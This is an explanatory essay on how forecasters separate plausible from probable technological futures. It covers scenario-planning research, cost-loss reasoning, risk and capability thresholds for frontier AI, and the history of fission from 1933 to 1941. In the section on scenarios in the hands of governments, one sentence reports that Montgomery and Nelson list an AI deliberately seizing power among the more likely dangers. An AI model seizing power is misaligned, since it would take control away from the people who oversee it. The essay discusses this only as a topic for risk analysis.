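# Telling Probable from Merely Plausible Technological Futures, and Warning When a Dangerous Threshold Is Near

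## Possible, plausible, probable, and what a risk threshold is

Technology forecasting is the attempt to judge what a technology will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Governments, companies and researchers use it to decide what to fund, regulate and prepare for. Much of the work is writing scenarios, which are descriptions of how events might unfold, usually in several steps, and deciding how seriously to take them. A related task is to warn people, early enough for them to respond, that a technology is close to a point where it could do grave harm. Physicists faced both tasks with nuclear fission in the 1930s, as AI developers do now with AI.

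People often mix up three words they use to sort scenarios. A future is possible if it contradicts nothing we know. It is plausible if someone can also tell a believable story of how it comes about, whether or not it is likely. It is probable if someone judges it likely. A forecaster can express how likely it is as a probability between 0 (it certainly will not happen) and 1 (it certainly will), or as a percentage.

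A plan to cover a large share of Europe's energy demand with solar power from North Africa is possible, since panels turn sunlight into electricity and cables can carry electricity under the sea. The plan is plausible if someone can describe a series of unsurprising steps that would achieve it: European governments agree to buy the power, investors lend the money, the North African governments stay stable enough to honour the contracts, and the builders finish the lines. It is probable only if all four steps together are more likely than not. If each step had a probability of 0.7 (an invented figure), given that the earlier ones had happened, the plan would have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. It would probably fail, even though each step was likely to follow from the ones before it.

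The solar plan comes from *Possible and Plausible Climate Futures*, a University of Hamburg blog post that uses it as an example of a future that is possible but not plausible. The post cites technical uncertainties, a high investment risk and political instability in North Africa. It follows the usage of CLICCS, a Hamburg climate research group whose *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2021* (2021) defines plausible futures as the possible ones that its researchers expect to unfold "with appreciable probability". On that definition, "plausible" already means fairly likely. Two people who agree on all the facts about the plan can therefore disagree about whether it is plausible because they define the word differently.

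### The dispute among scenario planners

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, observed that people in futures work often used the three terms interchangeably, and argued that keeping them apart would give the field a better idea of what it was working towards. But distinguishing the terms doesn't settle whether scenario planners should use probabilities. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, describes a split between planners who reject probability and others who insist that a scenario means little without one.

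In Intuitive Logics, the standard scenario-planning method in many fields, participants map the forces that drive an issue, group them into clusters, and name the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible for each cluster. They then pick the two clusters that combine the most uncertainty with the most impact, cross them in a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each box. Advocates of the method leave out probability because they think it ties people to what has happened before. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, accept part of this argument, because an analyst may give an extreme outcome a low probability based on very little knowledge, and a reader who sees only the number will then dismiss the outcome. But they doubt that replacing "probable" with "plausible" helps, because people also judge what is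 believable by what they already know, and the participants in their experiment interpreted the two words similarly.

Some writers have tried to define plausibility more firmly. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) call a scenario plausible enough when it holds enough evidence to count as "occurrable". They offer a set of indications to check for, which they illustrate on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Planners can then argue about plausibility with evidence, but they still have no probability for a scenario that passes. In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reviewed how risk analysts use the word and concluded that it mixes a judgement of likelihood with a judgement of how good the supporting knowledge is. They advise stating both, giving the likelihood as an imprecise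 probability (such as a range) and adding a verdict on the strength of the knowledge behind it. This seems right, because "between 1 and 10 percent, on weak evidence" gives someone who has to act on a scenario much more to work with than "plausible" alone.

Others in the field question the sharp line between plausibility and probability. They argue that treating the two as alternatives has hardened into rival schools of scenario planning, and that planners could combine the two concepts in more ways than either school allows. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, finds no consensus on the word's meaning and separates two roles that it plays. Plausibility can limit the scenarios considered by ruling out those not worth the time, and it can help people imagine and discuss futures they would otherwise have ignored. These roles conflict because a strict filter removes some of the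 strange futures that the exercise was supposed to bring into view.

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher of technology Nordmann arranges the terms as a ladder. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible but breaks the laws of physics. Time travel, in his view, breaks no such law but is beyond human capability. He considers the hydrogen economy technically possible but not feasible as long as making hydrogen takes more energy than people can get back from it. This example is questionable, because charging a battery also takes more energy than the battery returns, and whether the loss matters depends on whether people want hydrogen as a source of energy or as a store. Nordmann concedes that feasibility is contentious in any concrete case. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, as the past proves, but not plausible as public transport today. CLICCS's *How the Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook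 corresponds to other global assessments* also allows that a feasible pathway may not be plausible. Nordmann places the probable above the plausible, so people first decide whether to take a scenario seriously and then estimate its likelihood.

His ladder applies within one given world, whether real or invented. Assessing a scenario of the future means judging both how plausible it is that some changed world will succeed ours and how plausible an event is inside that world. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared". If machines could read minds, it would be quite plausible that the police would arrest people before they commit crimes, but a world with such machines is implausible. A world suffering a climate catastrophe is plausible enough, but he thinks it very implausible that anyone in it would hang huge mirrors between the earth and the sun. Nobody has a rule for combining the two judgements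 into one.

Probabilities do have such a rule, which is multiplication. If the changed world has a probability of 0.05 and the event has a probability of 0.9 within it, the two together have a probability of 0.045. A reader absorbed in the scenario will tend to remember the 0.9. This is a decent reason to ask for numbers, even rough ones, whenever a scenario starts from a doubtful assumption. Nordmann is more sceptical. He thinks no foresight method can settle judgements of this kind unless it first reduces them to claims about trends already under way, and he would prefer technology assessors to avoid such judgements.

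Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, replies that Nordmann takes too narrow a view of what people do when they discuss the future. Some exercises try to predict, but others explore several divergent futures at once or examine the assumptions behind an existing vision, and these are much less likely to make one future look settled or to create an illusion of control. The reply is a fair defence of scenario workshops but a weaker defence of warnings, because anyone who warns that a threshold is near is making a prediction. Urueña also cites other scholars' remark that a statement is plausible when it makes sense to a specific audience. If so, a warning may sound implausible to the people who need it without being any less probable.

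### When an improbable loss justifies action

A scenario does not have to be probable to deserve a response. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would fully prevent a loss of 1,000. Someone who does nothing loses, on average, the probability of the event times 1,000. Someone who takes the precaution pays 1 whatever happens. So the precaution is worth its price when

probability × loss > cost,

which here means a probability above 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent. An event with a probability of 0.5 percent is improbable by anyone's standards, and yet it clears this bar five times over: the precaution prevents an average loss of 5 for a price of 1. In 199 cases out of 200 the event would not have happened anyway, and the precaution will look like wasted money. It was still the right purchase.

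The rule requires a probability, and there may be no good estimate for a new technology. Suppose analysts can only place the probability between 0.01 percent and 1 percent. The average loss is then between 0.1 and 10, and the cost of acting is 1, so the rule favors acting at the high end of the range but not at the low end. Choosing a midpoint doesn't settle the question, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 0.5 percent, well above the 0.1 percent threshold. The geometric mean, which treats "ten times higher" and "ten times lower" as equal steps, is exactly at the threshold. A doctoral thesis, *Contributions to risk management*, raises a similar concern that the economic measures firms apply to safety and security spending may mislead if they leave out uncertainty and the background knowledge behind the figures.

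Precautions also rarely work completely, and the threshold for taking one rises as the fraction of the expected loss it removes falls. A precaution that removes half the expected loss is worth taking when the probability is above 0.2 percent, and one that removes a tenth is worth taking only above 1 percent. The same precaution may prevent much of the loss if people take it early and almost none if they take it late, so the threshold can change even when the probability doesn't.

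Very large losses raise a different problem. If the loss is a billion times the cost of preventing it, a probability of one in a billion is enough to justify the expense, and nobody can reliably tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. Any sufficiently terrible story would then justify some spending. Nordmann rejects this reasoning, using the suggestion that an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. He argues that the enormous stakes do not make up for the low probability, and that the suggestion remains implausible. Dismissing a suggestion this way is reasonable where physics gives strong grounds for it, but riskier where "implausible" only means "unfamiliar". The actual world, the last step on Nordmann's own ladder, includes much that once seemed implausible.

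### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Regulators of dangerous industries usually fix a limit in advance rather than work out costs and losses afresh for every decision. A risk threshold is such a limit on expected harm, a combination of likelihood and severity that is too high to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

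Some regulators limit large accidents more strictly than they would if they considered only expected loss, which is probability multiplied by loss. Under the Dutch nuclear threshold, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The permitted probability is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for 100, so the expected number of deaths the regulator tolerates falls as the accident gets bigger.

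AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of technical ability at which extra precautions are meant to start, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. These thresholds usually apply to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time. Developers can test a model for an ability before release, but the harm that follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A cruder measure is the amount of computation used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues would use computation only as that kind of first filter. It is easier to measure than capability or risk, but it is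 a weaker indicator of risk than capability is.

They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, in three steps. First, a regulator or company decides how much risk is too much. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. In one such path, for example, a group conceives of an attack, develops the weapon and uses it, and people die. Finally, the analysts use the risk models to work out the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit without added safeguards.

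As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten groups a year would try to build a certain weapon with a model's help, and that a regulator will let the model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that one of them succeeds. The model can then add no more than about 0.01 percentage points to each group's chance of success. This increase over what a group would manage without the model is called uplift. The capability threshold belongs at the level where evaluators think uplift reaches that size. If only one group would try, the regulator could accept ten times as much uplift per attempt.

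Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting limits on risk, not just on capabilities. A capability can be a poor proxy for harm, and a limit on harm keeps attention on what society cares about. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons alike, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one field than in the other. Setting a limit beforehand makes it harder to argue afterwards that whatever risk was found is acceptable, and it gives the risk estimates a role in decisions. It also leaves developers free to find better safeguards. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues noted that companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and to neglect how likely the harm was. Setting thresholds by what is possible can make them too strict.

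The main objection to risk thresholds is that the estimates are bad. There are few past incidents to learn from, companies know about the models while governments hold the intelligence about attackers, and a firm that wants to release a product has an incentive to produce low estimates. People also disagree about how to weigh lives against benefits. For these reasons, the paper recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions rather than determine them, and that companies rely mostly on capability thresholds day to day. This is a sensible compromise, but the second step still requires someone to estimate the number of groups and the uplift, which is hard. The main benefit is that analysts make these estimates before a particular release depends on them, when they have somewhat less reason to skew them.

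### The vocabulary of warning

A threshold helps only if someone notices in time that a technology is approaching it. A leading indicator is something measurable that changes before the technology reaches the threshold. For a town on a river, the water level at an upstream gauge is a leading indicator of flooding. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. If water takes six hours to travel from the gauge to the town, the gauge gives at most six hours of lead time. That is long enough to move cars but not to build a flood wall, so how much lead time is enough depends on the response.

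A false alarm is a warning given when no threshold is near, and a miss is a threshold that a technology reaches without warning. For a given indicator, lowering the trigger catches more real events but also causes more false alarms. Koessler and colleagues describe the same trade-off in setting risk thresholds, where the error can lie in the limit or in the estimate that analysts compare with it. They advise a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms, which means accepting more false alarms to avoid a miss.

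The number of false alarms worth tolerating depends on the cost of responding and the loss that a response would prevent. If the cost is 1 and the preventable loss is 1,000, a warning system breaks even when one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. In practice the tolerable number is lower, because people stop responding after many false alarms. But a run of false alarms is only weak evidence that the alarm was badly set. Testing this requires checking the forecasters' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For events with a stated probability of 0.1 percent, that takes thousands of comparable cases.

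## Experiments on how people judge scenarios

Scenario planners prefer "plausible" to "probable" because they expect it to make people consider more extreme futures. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this by changing only the word. In 2021 they recruited 264 graduates through the paid-research website Prolific and gave them one step of an Intuitive Logics scenario exercise. Participants studied diagrams of the forces behind monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price, with a simple diagram for one quantity and a more complex diagram for the other. They saw a recent figure for each (2,989 deaths and £264,244) and wrote down a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months ahead. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and a third "surprising" values.

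The average gap between the high and low values came out as follows:

| Word in the instructions | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |

The word "surprising" clearly widened the range of house prices. With the simple diagram, the average "surprising" values ran from £191,525 to £365,776. The paper labels these as differences from the starting price, but the ranges only make sense if they are the prices themselves. The p-value was below 0.001 in the comparisons with each of the other two words, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a probability below 0.1% if the words had no effect.

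The result for deaths is less reliable. "Surprising" again gave a wider range overall than "plausible" (p = 0.030) and "probable" (p = 0.016), but with the complex diagram, "plausible" gave a slightly wider range than "surprising". The standard deviation behind the figure of 39,935 is 124,269, so a few participants must have written enormous numbers. The diagram's complexity had no significant effect on either quantity.

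"Plausible" beat "probable" only for house prices, and the evidence was weak (p = 0.039). For deaths, the difference was not significant (p = 0.102). These p-values match one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Derbyshire and colleagues predicted the direction beforehand, so one-tailed tests are defensible, but a two-tailed test would put the house-price p-value at about 0.08. They conclude that people treat the two words as near synonyms. A safer reading is that any difference is small, and the experiment was too small to measure it well.

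In a questionnaire at the end, participants rated how well eleven descriptions fitted the word in their instructions. Ratings in the "plausible" group separated descriptions about strong evidence and high likelihood from those about a coherent cause and a compelling story, which is close to the usual distinction between probable and plausible. This complicates their conclusion further, because people may know the difference when they think about what the words mean but ignore it when they have to write down a number.

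The participants were not experts on epidemics or housing, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise brings knowledgeable people together for days. The experiment also measured how wide the ranges were without checking them against what later happened, and anyone can widen a range by writing down a bigger number. Still, changing one word is easy, and a planner who wants people to consider extremes has some reason to ask for surprises.

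### What people take probability words to mean

Even people who agree that an event is "probable" may have different probabilities in mind. In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands asked 881 Dutch speakers to put a percentage on 29 expressions of probability or frequency, used in neutral sentences such as one about whether a plan will succeed. For the Dutch equivalent of "probable", 90 percent of the answers were between 41 and 86 percent. For "possible", the same share of answers was between roughly 20 and 70 percent. People agreed more on extreme words such as "certain" and "impossible", but at least one in twenty put "never" at 32 percent or more.

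Statistical training made little difference. The 226 participants who called themselves statisticians gave average answers within four percentage points of everyone else's on every expression. The researchers recruited through Twitter and statistical societies, so the sample was unusually well educated, and the public as a whole may disagree even more. The average answers for opposite expressions also didn't add up to 100 percent. "Likely" averaged 75 percent and "unlikely" 16 percent.

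Official definitions of probability words don't reliably change how people read them. European guidance on medicines reserves "common" for side effects that occur in 1 to 10 percent of patients, but patients who read that constipation was a common side effect put its frequency at 34 percent on average. Printing the number in brackets next to the word seems to work better than publishing a table of definitions, which few people look up. This is an easy way to improve warnings about technology. If a report calls a disaster "unlikely (5 to 10 percent)", a minister has much less room to read that as "it won't happen".

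### Why detail persuades

However, a good story can sway people even when they estimate probabilities as numbers. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) ran an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of their 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations.

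An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension, because every future with both includes a suspension. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for a suspension with an invasion. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The same forecasters gave 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

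*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, points out that each group saw only one of the two statements, so the result can't be explained by people reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The comparison doesn't tell us which group was further from the truth. The detailed story may have inflated the estimates, or the people who saw the bare statement may have failed to think of the ways it could come about and guessed too low. Either way, at least one group was wrong, and the forecasters' estimates depended on how much detail the statement gave them.

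Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to the causal link between the two events. Suppose an invasion of Poland had a 1 percent probability, and a suspension had a 40 percent probability if the invasion happened (both figures are invented). The probability of both events would be 0.4 percent. Readers find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be *after* an invasion, so they start from 40 percent and don't lower it enough to account for the chance that the invasion never happens.

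Their other experiments support this account. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. About 58 percent chose the second option. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man, so that age could no longer explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29 percent. A motive can have the same effect as a cause. Students thought it more likely that a smuggler had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee for any reason. In their experience, an added motive is most persuasive when it is believable but not the first one that comes to mind, which is also true of a good twist in a scenario.

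Some psychologists have objected that people may not use "probability" in the mathematical sense. When asked how probable a story is, they may instead judge how coherent it is. The objection is partly right, because people are much less likely to rate a detailed description as more probable than one part of it when experimenters ask how many people out of a given number fit each. But wording doesn't explain all of the error. When Tversky and Kahneman offered bets on sequences of die rolls without using the word "probability", most people still chose a longer sequence over a shorter one that it contained. When the researchers explained the argument for the shorter sequence to a new group, 76 percent accepted it, so people can follow the logic even though most don't apply it unprompted.

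### Multiplying steps and counting routes

Readers can correct for a story's persuasiveness by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, as in the example of solar power from North Africa. Five steps at 80 percent each give a combined probability of about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

Splitting a scenario into stages can also make its probability seem too low. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, criticised the statistician Nate Silver for a forecast of this kind. In August 2015, Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and arrived at a probability of 2 percent. Six stages with a chance of a little over one half each would give that figure. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but Yudkowsky thinks the method is biased, because adding stages lowers the answer unless the forecaster is willing to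 give some of them very high probabilities.

People who have learned to fear overconfidence are reluctant to assign high probabilities to the individual steps of a scenario. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination at about 75 percent. That implied roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention after that. Without the market, the 90 percent estimate might have sounded reckless.

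The steps may also be correlated. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 95 percent chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 65 percent chance. Any one step then has an overall chance of 80 percent, as before. But the chance that all five succeed is

½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44,

compared with 0.33 if the steps were independent. Each success is evidence that the technology is easy, so by the time four steps have succeeded, the fifth has a chance of about 90 percent. A forecaster who still writes 80 percent has forgotten to update. Multiplication is valid here too, provided each figure is the chance of a step *given* that the earlier ones have happened. Those conditional figures are hard to estimate, and forecasters probably tend to set them too low.

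Finally, a scenario describes one route, and an outcome may have several. If three independent routes lead to the same disaster and each has a 33 percent chance, the disaster fails to happen only if all three fail:

1 − 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.70.

So the disaster has a 70 percent probability, even though no single scenario leading to it is probable. Picking apart one scenario is therefore not enough to dismiss the danger.

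*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of routes, each slightly overestimated, will make almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes at 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but if the true figure is 3 percent each, the chance is 26 percent. Simply adding the three probabilities above would also overstate the total, giving 99 percent. Correlation, which makes a chain of steps more likely to hold, makes it less likely that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds. If all three routes to the disaster need the same missing component, their combined probability may be little more than 33 percent.

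Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimates of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman defended the method in a reply appended to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, saying that his figures were conditional on the earlier steps and that he had left out alternative routes because one route seemed far more likely than the rest. In his own post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he adds that two bad examples don't show that a method is bad, and that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get past each step, with fairly good results. The sales comparison gives his case only limited support, because a business can check its figures against thousands of earlier customers, while a forecaster of a new technology has no such record. Breaking a scenario into steps is still useful because it shows where two people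 disagree, but the final probability is less reliable than its apparent precision suggests.

### Scenarios in the hands of governments

Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply this psychology to governments that commission fictional scenarios about AI and other new technologies. They accept that officials have a reason to do so, because thinking about impact instead of probability makes it harder to treat a small risk as zero. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies had warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons but failed to act because they thought such a plot highly unlikely.

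But leaving probabilities out of a scenario doesn't stop readers from forming their own. Montgomery and Nelson expect the conjunction fallacy to make AI scenarios seem more likely as they become more detailed and vivid. Frightening scenarios can also lead people to neglect probability altogether. When an agency asks for scenarios about one threat, the request itself makes that threat seem more likely.

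The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher found that 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, an American research organisation, assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the military to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which raised the risk of an accidental war. The drawbacks of a precaution therefore include any new danger it creates. However, a surprise attack may have been unlikely partly because both sides had prepared for one.

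Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", in which scenarios avoid heroic assumptions about breakthroughs and about how quickly organisations adopt new tools. They also want agencies to commission several scenarios, including commonplace ones, and this advice is hard to fault. The minimal rewrite will improve most scenarios, but it will also rule out the correct one whenever a breakthrough really is coming. It also depends heavily on personal judgment. They call the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips "extraordinarily implausible" and list an AI that deliberately seizes power among the "more likely dangers", but they give no probability for either.

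### Catastrophe stories and present harms

A vivid scenario might also do harm by drawing attention away from other problems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies discuss risk, quotes this demand as typical of critics, who worry that stories of extinction distract people from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

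*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and some British. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome.

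Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the February 2024 experiment and 0.25 in the June one. The headlines did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harms. In every group of the June experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe but expected both to have about the same impact if they occurred.

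In one contrary result, from May 2024, people who had read the existential headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (adjusted p = 0.051), and it did not appear in June among 4,800 participants. A real distraction effect should have appeared again in the larger sample, so chance is the likelier explanation.

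The "capability" question also mixed probability with possibility, which this kind of research needs to separate. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so a higher score could mean that catastrophe now seemed more probable or only more possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

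The experiments measured opinions after a single reading, and their results count strongly against the simplest version of the worry, in which people hear about extinction and stop caring about bias. They do not show whether long-term risks take up legislatures' limited time or research funders' limited money at the expense of present risks, since a person can rate every risk as serious without choosing between them. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes is suitably careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

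For those who want to warn the public, the bigger difficulty may be that extinction stories don't move people much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, report from message tests that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. They want to mobilise people, and messages that do this don't necessarily convey the right probability, though even an accurate warning is of little use if nobody acts on it.

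### The planners' defence

Scenario planners can reply that most of these experiments test scenarios as forecasts, and that scenarios aren't meant for forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman partly agreed. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate that probability.

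Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a fictional smallpox attack on the United States, supports the planners' view. According to Montgomery and Nelson, it showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those weaknesses would matter in many epidemics, so officials could learn from the exercise without knowing how likely a smallpox attack was.

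*Desirable, Possible, Probable, Plausible, Impossible*, an essay by a foresight practitioner, uses the Dutch results to defend the method. It argues that if even everyday words for likelihood have no stable meaning, nobody should expect objective boundaries between a trend, a weak signal and a wildcard (an improbable event with a large impact). In its account, teams negotiate these labels and benefit from having to say what evidence supports a label and what would change their minds. The essay also argues against turning everything into numbers, on the grounds that this would remove too much interpretation. This is a reasonable description of a good workshop, but it doesn't show that numbers would make one worse. A team could have the same discussion and then have each member write down a percentage, which would show whether those who settled on "plausible" agreed on how likely the scenario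 was.

Planners can also say that the benefit comes from the whole process, including several days of argument among people who know the subject, which a 20-minute online task can't capture. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that this limits their findings. They estimate that a proper test would need several hundred motivated and knowledgeable people in matched teams, all working on the same problem for days. They suspect this difficulty is the main reason researchers have run so few experiments on a method that so many organisations use.

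## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1946

Unlike people in an experiment, who judge a scenario once in a few minutes, physicists judged the prospect of atomic power repeatedly over eight years and changed their minds as evidence came in. In 1933 the most eminent of them dismissed it. By 1941 a committee of physicists was telling the British government that it could build an atomic bomb.

### From "moonshine" to a bomb

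On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine" (*The Times*, quoted in Today in Science History). He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms and used far more energy than they released, but people now cite the remark as a classic expert blunder. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limited the claim to present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal", and Bohr and Einstein agreed with him. A wire report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), left out this qualification and reported only that experiments had proved the hope to be moonshine.

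Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the speech and looked for a way round it. According to Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, the answer came to him as he crossed a street. If a nucleus split by one neutron released two more, the reaction could keep itself going. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he knew of no element that behaved this way. Beryllium, his first candidate, turned out to be stable, and experiments on indium also failed. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. His letter is dated 21 December 1938. Anderson dates the discovery of fission to the next day, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium.

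The fragments of a split uranium nucleus have more neutrons than they need, so they seemed likely to shed some. In early 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about this for fear that Germany would build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" His colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Once Fermi had given a number, the disagreement was about what to do. Under the cost-and-loss rule, a 10 percent chance of a weapon that could decide a war justifies considerable precaution.

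The story comes from Szilard, who recorded it about twenty years later, and it reflects well on him. Anderson, Fermi's graduate student collaborator, gives a fairer picture of Fermi. By his account, Fermi raised the possibility of neutron emission at a conference on 26 January 1939 and was listing experiments to test it three days later. Szilard also says that both men wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing down the possibility and for Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The later success of the chain reaction doesn't show that 10 percent was a bad estimate in January 1939, because one event can't test anyone's calibration.

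Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, which he used with a block of beryllium to produce slow neutrons. Any fast neutrons from uranium exposed to them would have to come from fission. On the afternoon of 3 March, he and Walter Zinn saw fast neutrons, the first new evidence. Fermi's 10 percent estimate was for two steps together, the release of neutrons and a working chain reaction. If he had given the first step even odds (an invented figure), this result should have doubled his estimate to 20 percent.

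The second step took much longer, because a chain reaction needs enough neutrons to survive and split further nuclei. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard tried uranium in water, which slows neutrons and makes them better at splitting uranium. They believed the mixture would sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons and that with less water the uranium would absorb more. Szilard turned to graphite, which his calculations in July 1939 favoured. In early 1940 he read a French paper on uranium and water and concluded that graphite would make the difference. Fermi had read the same paper and thought "not much" of it. According to the chapter *Statement of the Problem* in the official American history, physicists still could not decide in the summer of 1940 whether a chain reaction was possible.

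A bomb turned out to be easier to predict by considering uranium-235 alone, a rare form that makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Bohr had suggested that the fissions came mostly from uranium-235, and tests on separated samples at Columbia confirmed it. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum estimating that a bomb would need at least about 600 grams of pure uranium-235, whereas earlier estimates for natural uranium had run to tonnes. They also estimated that a 5-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. Their minimum was far too low (a bare sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms), but an aircraft could carry even the correct amount.

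The British government set up the MAUD Committee to check whether a uranium bomb was feasible. In their report of July 1941, the members wrote that they had begun "with more scepticism than belief". By then they had better measurements of how readily uranium-235 splits, and a workable plan for separating it. They concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, although nobody had yet produced a chain reaction.

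### Who could receive a warning

No office in the American government was responsible for receiving such a warning. In March 1939 Fermi told a Navy committee that uranium might produce a controllable or an explosive reaction, but added that the data might not support accurate predictions. The only follow-up was a phone call from Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser, who asked another physicist who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July, Gunn told Szilard that the Navy had almost no way to fund the research.

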